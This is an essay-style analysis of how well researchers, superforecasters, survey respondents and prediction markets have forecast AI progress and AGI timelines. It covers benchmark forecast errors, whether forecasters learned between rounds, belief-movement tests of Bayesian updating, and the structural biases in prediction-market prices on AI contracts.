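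These changes also aren't revisions, because most respondents differed from one survey to the next. Alexander noted in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only 45 of about 740 people in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016. The 2023 survey added researchers from four more publication venues to the original two. The newcomers' opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original venues, so the wider invitation probably doesn't explain the 13-year fall. Grace and colleagues found it very unlikely that the fall was an accident of who happened to answer (p = 0.0001). This is good evidence that opinion in the field had shifted, but it doesn't show how any one researcher revised a forecast.

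The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than the passage of a year. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others gave its chance of arriving within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Forecasts still fell from 2022, because even 34 years is less than the combined figure of 37 years from the earlier survey.

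The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year earlier. Alexander compared 32 milestones from the 2016 and 2022 surveys and found that the median shift over those six years was three years later. The mean shift was only about one year later, because three difficult milestones, including publishable mathematical theorems, had moved 14 to 29 years earlier.

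Alexander saw the three-year shift as half of a bad habit of always saying that a hard problem is the same number of years away. Such forecasts can be reasonable, since someone waiting for a die to land on a particular number should expect the same wait after every failed roll. But this reasoning applies only to milestones that nobody has reached. In 2019 the AI Pluribus beat champion poker players, and all three judges who graded the milestones agreed that this counted as playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The researchers who answered in 2022 predicted that AI would reach that milestone in 2027.

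## Errors in forecasts of benchmark scores

A benchmark is a set of problems on which researchers score AI systems. A forecast of next year's best score resolves next year, so a tester can check whether the errors (actual score minus forecast) average zero. Nobody can yet do this for forecasts of AGI dates. An average above zero means forecasters underestimated progress. A tester can also check whether errors in one round predict errors in the next.

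Comparing forecast errors across rounds is fair only if the forecasters knew the earlier outcome before they forecast again. Otherwise, a single surprise, such as a breakthrough in early 2022, can make a forecaster's predictions for both 2022 and 2023 too low. A forecaster who has seen the 2022 score and still predicts too low a score for 2023 may have failed to learn from her first error.

### Steinhardt's contest

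In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The third benchmark tested whether a system could recognise images altered to fool it, and the fourth tested whether it could understand short videos.

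The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the outcome was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Video scores also rose somewhat faster than expected, but scores on the altered images rose more slowly.

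The error of almost 38 points on MATH arose because Google's model Minerva set a new record on the day the question resolved. The old record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been about six points too high. When the best score moves in jumps like this, one resolved question is very weak evidence of bias.

Hypermind's software may also have made the forecasters look worse, because it limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a wider limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance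 of a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026.

One reader of Steinhardt's report suggested that the forecasters could have checked in 2021 how quickly scores had risen on older benchmarks. On the language benchmark LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who checked a few such histories would have given a large jump on MATH a higher probability, though the reader admitted to thinking of this only afterwards.

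Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the 2023 round in July 2022, after seeing how badly the first round had gone. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported best scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so his median forecasts were slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better.

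Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were too low on MMLU again. Their median in mid-July 2022 was 72.5%, almost 14 points below the outcome, although they had just seen their previous forecast miss by 11 points. Steinhardt had also pointed out in advance that a model combining two published methods should already reach about 74%. A median below that estimate is better evidence of underreaction than the first-round errors, since the forecasters could have known about the estimate at the time.

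The forecasters could not have had all the relevant information, though. GPT-4 set the 2023 record, and one participant stayed out of the question because they had known its MMLU score months before the public did. A reader asked whether some of the Hypermind entries were left over from 2021. If so, part of the second error came from forecasters not updating their entries, as with the old entries on Metaculus.

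### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, including four about AI performance. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

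| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows are best read as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, since forecasters rarely give much probability to one exact score. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's values for these probabilities would average about 50%, because outcomes would fall in the upper half of the forecaster's distribution as often as in the lower half. Both groups' figures were well below 50%, and the superforecasters' were lower than the experts' on every question.

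The superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

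Some of the superforecasters' trouble with AI came from overlooking public news. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024, even though Minerva had just scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts substantially in the final stage. Steinhardt thought they might have run out of time in the first stage, but he still took the low numbers as a sign of poor intuitions about AI.

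### Four surprises or one

If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all of them would have been:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

The product of the superforecasters' four probabilities is about 3 in 100,000, and the experts' product is 0.2%. Multiplying any four probabilities gives a small number. Even if every outcome had been at the middle of a forecaster's distribution, the product would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A fairer test is how often a calibrated forecaster would get a product as small on four independent questions. This would happen about one time in 130 for the superforecasters' product and about one time in eight for the experts'.

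So even if the outcomes were independent, the evidence against the superforecasters would be much weaker than a probability of 3 in 100,000 implies, and the evidence against the experts would be slight. The outcomes were surely not independent, because larger models and better training methods raise scores on all these tests, and a system that can win gold at the Olympiad will probably also do well on the easier problems in MATH.

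The probability that all four results occur can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. For the superforecasters, that was the gold medal, at 2.3%. For the experts, the limit is 8.6%. The joint probability would reach the limit if a single cause drove all four results, so that the three high scores always occurred when the gold medal did.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 saw a 10% chance that AI progress would speed up sharply. If it did, she would give the four outcomes in the table chances of 60%, 50%, 80% and 20%. If it didn't, she would give them chances low enough that her overall probabilities match the table. Her probability of all four is then about 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48%. That is more than 150 times the figure for independent outcomes, even though her forecast for each outcome is the same in both cases.

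Correlated errors can look like bias. A biased forecaster's errors don't average to zero over many separate periods. But an unbiased forecaster can still be too low on every question in one period if all the questions depend on the same unlikely development and it happens. Four results from the same three years can't show whether forecasters habitually underestimate AI or reasonably gave a 10% chance to a speed-up that then occurred. Further rounds of forecasts, with different news, give a better test.

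### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people gave the website AI Digest their forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was much more optimistic about AI progress than the tournament's superforecasters. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

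| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts' reference score = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
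| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high, and two were too low. Five related benchmarks in one year can't prove that a group of forecasters is unbiased, but these errors were very different from those on MATH in 2022.

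The reasons some forecasters gave help explain the misses. On Cybench, some didn't extend the existing trend, and many expected companies to hide high scores because hacking ability would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters reasoned that companies were competing for high scores and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI considered those arguments sound and couldn't explain why the score had stopped at 81%.

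The near-perfect median on FrontierMath combines forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median after it was about 10% too high. By February 2025, 15 people had answered the same question on Metaculus, with a median of 65.7%, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). That median later fell to 42.4%. These forecasters overreacted to one impressive result, moving much too far and then reversing most of the change.

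Part of that error came from projecting growth from a starting score that was too high. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but Epoch AI's tests determined the outcome, and o3's best score on those was about 19%.

A starting value that was too low also explains some of the revenue error, but not most of it. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the outcome, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

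Forecasters could also enter a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, with 70% for Cybench and 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark average is encouraging, but many people were forecasting the same few outcomes, so their ranges are not hundreds of independent tests.

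*AI 2027* made bolder forecasts and erred in the opposite direction. It predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With data to July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was an exception, reaching about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

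### Forecasts for 2026

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced AI Digest's second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. The survey covers all of 2026, so its forecasts can't be fully compared with results until the end of the year. Some of the LEAP panel's forecasts have already proved wrong.

In late 2025, the expert panel's median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this meant five problems out of 15. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the exact score is partly luck, but the median forecast for 2030 was clearly much too low.

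In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The highest measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

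Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, collected more such cases in October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He recalled forecasting 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the best score was 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rate to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion in July.

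Scoring these questions before the end of the year will mostly turn up underestimates, though. Most of them are about the best result by a certain date, and a best result can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong in May, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the last day of December. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high, but nobody can score it yet.

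The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large to dismiss in this way. The miss on task length can be dismissed, because the May measurement was still below the expert and superforecaster medians. Scores can rise a long way in the remaining months, so an early result near the median makes a large underestimate likely but doesn't prove it.

### Whether forecasters learned

If forecasters had been learning steadily, their errors would have shrunk from round to round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes Steinhardt's contest as evidence that machine-learning researchers had improved by its second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence that researchers improved is weaker than it sounds, because Steinhardt based his low opinion of their forecasts in 2022 on casual conversations,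 while the better forecasts he saw a year later were written and had some money at stake. The people who chose to submit them may also have known more than the average researcher.

The later rounds have the same problem. Errors were large in 2022, mostly small in the AI Digest survey and large again in LEAP, but different people took part each time. The AI Digest group may have done well on benchmarks because it attracted people who expected fast progress, and progress was fast that year. The group's success doesn't show that anyone had learned from the tournament.

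Following the same forecasters over several rounds, as the previous section did for AGI dates, is more useful, but few have a record of more than one round. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores twice. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her 2025 forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The only exception was FrontierMath, because she had answered a week before o3.

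In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest software task AI could complete half the time would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February was measured at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours. Her errors therefore changed sign between the two years, which a fixed bias would not produce. One change of sign is far too little data to estimate a correlation, but it counts against the idea that every forecaster always underestimates progress.

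By August, her forecasts for tasks that are harder to measure also looked too slow. She had chosen ten, from planning a child's birthday party to publishing in a leading mathematics journal. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, but progress in party planning and video was roughly in line with it, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

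In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts on all four questions. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, their median year for an AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years before the experts'. Superforecasters may have learned something since 2022, but the two panels don't have all the same members, so the change could also reflect who took part.

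In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the two. That was reasonable if he thought the trends equally likely, but it meant he was bound to err in the same direction on most questions, whichever trend held. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration, and he assumed that going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark was much harder than going from 2% to 4%. He says he had corrected these mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

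A forecaster's uncertainty about the trend would produce correlated errors without bias, at least at first. Once the faster trend had lasted another year, a forecaster who still predicted scores halfway between the slower and faster trends would be underreacting. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs forecasts by the same people before and after each year's results, preferably on benchmarks that don't all depend on the same models.

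### Ceilings

Forecast errors on a benchmark may shrink even if forecasters learn nothing, because scores can't exceed 100%. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 97%, so it can be at most three points too low. After the best score reached 94% in September 2026, even a forecaster who always expects no further progress could be at most six points too low. A fair comparison between rounds therefore needs benchmarks on which scores still have room to rise.

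The highest achievable score on a benchmark may also be lower than the official maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, between 5% and 10% of the problems probably contain mistakes. Together, the many models Epoch AI had run on it had solved 87% of the problems. The survey's median forecast of 88% was close to that practical limit, so it had much more room to be too high than too low. On RE-Bench, a few people forecast scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, apparently without checking it.

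A forecast of a score near 100% can be badly mistaken even if it misses by only a few points. The log-odds scale from the section on martingales accounts for this, because each point counts for more on that scale as a score approaches 100%. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7.1 points too high and the one for OSWorld was 12.6 points too low, but in log-odds the errors are almost equal in size, at −0.55 and +0.57. Averaging the errors in points would therefore suggest a clearer tendency to underestimate these two benchmarks than averaging them in log-odds.

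METR's measure has a practical maximum, though no official one, because the researchers are running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. Cotra reported that the test set contained only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the February model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to tell whether a forecast of 10 hours or one of 40 hours had the smaller error.

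Some benchmarks also change while people are forecasting scores on them. A July 2025 update altered most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. Part of the 12.6-point error could therefore come from changes in the test, although forecasters are very unlikely to have expected those changes.

### Which benchmarks people forecast

The choice of questions can create or hide a bias. In 2023 Javier Prieto examined 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. He looked up the percentile of each outcome in the crowd's forecast distribution. If the crowd is unbiased and calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. He found no significant departure from that pattern across the full set of questions.

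When Prieto (2023) split the questions by subject in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, he found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These biases had cancelled out in the overall result. A tournament with more benchmark questions would have made the same forecasters look too pessimistic about AI progress. Prieto also doubted that every non-benchmark question measured AI progress, since one concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

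The benchmarks used in forecasting questions aren't a random sample. People tend to write questions about new, well-known tests whose scores are likely to change, and AI companies work hardest on the tests that get the most attention. Anthropic, for example, often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which involved altered images. Neither the tournament's published AI results nor the AI Digest survey included a similar benchmark.

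Benchmark tasks also tend to be easy to specify and score. Cotra noticed that she had chosen her ten milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. A forecaster who underestimates benchmark scores may still be right about the slower, messier work that many definitions of AGI include. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than other respondents, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

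## Probability movements and prediction-market prices

Regressing each revision on the one before works badly for most AI forecasts, because the series are short and the gaps between forecasts are uneven. Augenblick and Rabin's test of how far probabilities move allows for uneven gaps, but it needs probabilities rather than predicted dates, and preferably many questions that have already resolved. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, provide plenty of probabilities and resolved questions.

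### Movement and uncertainty

Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. A forecast that goes from 25% to 50% and then to 0% has a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty between two times, and it is negative if the forecaster becomes less certain.

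For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected uncertainty reduction. Someone who keeps changing her mind by large amounts should, on average, be learning a lot. The proof needs one line of algebra. When a forecast moves from p to q, the movement minus the uncertainty reduction is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number for her. Since p − q averages zero by the martingale property, its product with 2p − 1 also averages zero. The same is true of every later step, so the sum over all steps averages zero too.

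If the question resolves, no uncertainty remains at the end, so the expected movement over the whole series equals the initial uncertainty. A forecaster who starts at 50% should expect a total movement of 0.25, whether the news arrives all at once or gradually.

In the two-coin example, Ruth starts with a 25% chance that both will come up heads, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. If it is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is also 0.1875.

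The next table shows the test applied to all four coin forecasters. Owen ignored the first toss, Nadia moved only half as far as she should have, and Karl remembered only the latest toss.

| | Average movement | Uncertainty at the start | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 0.188 | 0.188 | 1.00 |
| Owen | 0.188 | 0.188 | 1.00 |
| Nadia | 0.156 | 0.188 | 0.83 |
| Karl | 0.313 | 0.188 | 1.67 |

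Nadia underreacts, moving her forecast 17% too little. Karl moves his 67% too much, although he is perfectly calibrated. Owen passes, as he did on Nordhaus's test.

### A steady climb and a single jump

Squaring the changes means that a large move counts for more than several small ones that cover the same distance. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it eventually happens. If she climbs through 20%, 35%, 55% and 80% to 100%, her movement is:

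0.1² + 0.15² + 0.2² + 0.25² + 0.2² = 0.175

If she stays at 10% until the event happens and then jumps to 100%, her movement is 0.9² = 0.81. Her uncertainty falls from 0.09 to zero either way.

Both movements exceed 0.09, but a good forecaster could have produced either one. Someone who stays at 10% until the end has a one-in-ten chance of a movement of 0.81 and a nine-in-ten chance of dropping to zero, a movement of 0.01, so the expected movement is 0.09. The climber could also have dropped to zero at any stage. At 10%, she should have had an even chance of reaching 20%, and at 20%, a four-in-seven chance of reaching 35%. Averaged over all the paths her forecasts could have taken, her movement is also 0.09.

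Critics accuse AGI forecasters of underreacting, and the climb resembles the pattern they complain about. Underreaction should produce too little movement, but the climber's movement is almost twice her uncertainty reduction, which taken alone would suggest that she overreacted.

In the formula, 2p − 1 is negative when p is below 50%, so any rise counts as excess movement. A forecaster whose probability of AGI by some year has risen from 5% to 50% has become less certain, so all of her movement is excess, however slowly it happened. To detect underreaction, a tester also needs questions on which the probability started low and fell to zero.

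### What one series can show

Because movement can't be negative, a Bayesian's total is unlikely to be very large. If she starts at 50%, her movement should reach 5 at most one time in twenty, since its average can't exceed 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin proved that the level reached at most one time in twenty is below 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that it is about 1.31. A forecaster who moves back and forth between 40% and 60% adds 0.04 with each move, so she would reach 1.31 after 33 moves.

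No such limit exists for small movements. Suppose a politician will win an election if he gets through the next 100 days without a gaffe, and he has a 50% chance of doing so. Each quiet day raises his chance slightly. If he wins, the total movement is 0.0026, about a hundredth of the uncertainty removed, and a perfect forecaster will see this half the time. With more days, the movement would be even smaller. So a single series of small moves can never show that someone updates too little.

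Tests on many series are much more informative, because the average excess should be close to zero. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the usual statistical formulas only when the total movement across all series is at least 3. That takes about 12 resolved questions that start at 50%, or 33 that start at 10%. The Metaculus estimates for weak AGI before 2028 have a total movement of about 0.02.

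With enough data, the movement test can detect some biases better than a test for serial correlation between consecutive revisions. In one simulation, forecasters gave each signal 85% of its proper weight. With 100 series, the movement test detected this bias 63% of the time and the serial correlation test 14% of the time. With ten series, both tests usually missed it, with detection rates of 13% and 8%.

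The movement test also misses some errors. At 50%, 2p − 1 is zero, so a forecaster could move from 50% to 75% on every question without failing. The test is poor at detecting a wrong starting probability, and checking whether the average revision is zero works better. Overreaction on some questions can also cancel underreaction on others.

Forecast dates are harder to test because we can learn little from the size of a revision unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was. For an average date, the expected movement in squared years equals the expected fall in the variance. If a forecaster's average AGI date switches between 2035 and 2045 ten times, the movement is 1,000 squared years. That is unremarkable if her standard deviation was 32 years at the start, because her variance was then about 1,000. If it was five years, her variance was only 25, and she should have given that much movement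 at most a 2.5% chance.

We can't call a series of mean dates too erratic for a Bayesian without knowing the forecaster's initial variance. The squares of Lifland's revisions add up to 271 squared years. If his medians had been means, that total would be unremarkable for a forecaster who began with a standard deviation of 17 years or more, which is plausible for someone whose median in 2021 was 2060.

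### Volunteers and sports bettors

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which 3,408 people forecast 291 events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. Random errors in the forecasts would also add movement, but to produce an excess this large, the typical error on a forecast near 50% would have to be about 13 percentage points.

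Some people consistently showed more excess movement than others. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so participants may have had little reason to limit their excess movement.

Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came much closer to the amount of movement expected of a martingale. Across more than 286,000 sporting events, they moved 4.6% more than expected. When Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, the excess fell to 1.2%.

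Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, divided games in five sports into 24 periods. Early in a game, when a score seldom does much to decide the result, prices moved more than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. Later, they generally moved less than warranted. The two errors largely cancel over a whole game, so the average conceals them.

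They found the same thing in a controlled experiment. People saw a card drawn from one of two decks with known proportions of diamonds and spades, and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The decks were equally likely beforehand, so the right answer depended only on how strongly the card favoured one of them. People overreacted when the right answer was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above. By the researchers' estimates, evidence that should raise a forecast from 50% to 52% raises it to about 53%, while evidence that should raise it from 50% to 90% raises it only to about 83%.

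Options on the S&P 500 share index gave similar results. Months before an option expired, implied probabilities moved back and forth although little uncertainty disappeared. In the last two weeks before expiry, they moved as much as the fall in uncertainty justified, or less.

If AI forecasters behave the same way, they overreact to rumours and minor benchmark scores and underreact to major results. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people underreact to the number of signals they receive, so someone could overreact to each new model and still underreact to twenty of them taken together. But no one has measured this for AI, and at least one case doesn't fit the pattern. The Metaculus forecasters overreacted to OpenAI's o3 result on FrontierMath, even though it was strong evidence.

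### Contracts on AI

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people usually read a price of 64 cents as a 64% chance. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while those on Manifold use play money. All three have contracts on AI questions, such as which company will have the best model at the end of the month or whether OpenAI will release a new model by a certain date.

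No published study appears to have run a movement test or a serial-correlation test on AI contracts. AI contracts are a small part of prediction markets. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) found that sports accounted for about 90% of trading on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together accounted for over 80% on Polymarket.

The nearest evidence on serial correlation comes from political prediction markets. *Exploiting Mean-Reversion in Decentralized Prediction Markets* reports that Clinton and Huang studied more than 2,500 political contracts on four exchanges and found weak or negative serial correlation in daily price changes. That fits the daily reversals on Metaculus, and noise could explain both.

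Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied calibration using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices of political contracts were too close to 50% at almost every distance from the close. One week before the close, a contract at 70 cents paid out about 83% of the time, so its price would rise by 13 cents on average before it resolved. Prices more than a month ahead were also too close to 50% in most subjects, though not in entertainment. A movement test would show too little movement, because the prices start near 50% and later have to move away from it.

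Le put technology launches in a miscellaneous category and did not estimate their calibration. AI contracts may or may not share the pattern.

### Why prices drift without anyone being wrong

Prices can move predictably even when traders know the true probability. One reason is that money tied up in a contract can't earn a return elsewhere. Suppose everyone agrees that an event won't happen within the next year, but the Yes share still costs 3 cents. A trader can buy the No share for 97 cents and collect $1 a year later, for a return of 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4%, the trade isn't worth making, so the price can stay at 3 cents.

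At that interest rate, a Yes contract on an impossible event can cost up to almost 18 cents five years before the deadline, 3.8 cents one year before, 2 cents six months before and 1 cent three months before. Traders can't make money from this fall, even though it is predictable. A low price on a distant AGI contract may therefore be very weak evidence of the chance of AGI, unless the exchange pays interest on traders' positions.

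The same problem keeps the prices of very likely events too low. Page and Clemen found both errors in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. When a market still had over 100 days to run, its price was off by between 4.7 and 10.9 points, according to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*.

Prices also drift as deadlines approach, as does any forecast for a fixed date. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) give an example in *Whether Is Not When*. One week before the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Polymarket contract for an attack by that date cost 20 cents, while the contract for 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders thought an attack was likely but not imminent. If the attack had come in March, the February contract would have fallen to zero without anyone changing their mind about whether an attack would happen.

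In 282 such groups of contracts, Fan and colleagues found that only about one-eighth of the information in the prices concerned when the event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would. That could be a problem for contracts on AI releases, because few people doubt that OpenAI will release another model, so the bets are almost entirely about the date. However, some people know release dates in advance. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting on an OpenAI release shortly before GPT-5.2 came out. A price can therefore move for good reason before any public news.

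Trading costs let small pricing errors persist. SailGP's *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026* (2026) lists a Kalshi contract on whether Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro before August, priced at 50 cents for Yes and 56 cents for No. Someone who thought the chance was 47% would expect to lose money on average by buying either. Even before fees, only traders who put the chance below 44% or above 50% could expect to profit.

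Thin trading makes prices noisier. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* listed four candidates, only one of which could win. Their displayed chances added up to 149% before anyone had traded, and to about 102% after $23,063 of trading.

Noise of this kind can greatly inflate the movement that a test measures. If each day's price contains a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the errors add about 0.0008 to the expected movement per day, or 0.29 over a year. That is more than the total movement a Bayesian should expect from a starting price of 50 cents, so a tester who ignored the noise would wrongly conclude that traders overreact.

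Traders may also value a payout more in some outcomes than in others. A programmer who fears that AI will take her job might pay 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, even if she thinks the chance is 20%, because she would get the money when she needed it. If many people buy the contract as insurance, its price will start too high and tend to fall. To treat a price as a probability, Augenblick and Rabin had to assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to traders whichever way the event turns out. That is reasonable for a football match, but AGI could change people's incomes and what money can buy.

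Prices for the same event can also differ between exchanges. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's in the last weeks of the 2024 presidential election. The two prices moved closely together, so a test of revisions would give similar results for both, even though at least one was too high or too low.

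### Changes in how people read a rule

A contract pays according to its written rule, which may not match the event people have in mind. DeFi Rate points out that Kalshi's contracts on the best AI model name a model, while some of Polymarket's name only a company. A trader who bets on one Claude model on Kalshi loses if another Claude model comes first. Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so a new leader could emerge in between. Polymarket's rule for August 2025, which Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces, broke ties alphabetically, so Google would have won a tie with xAI.

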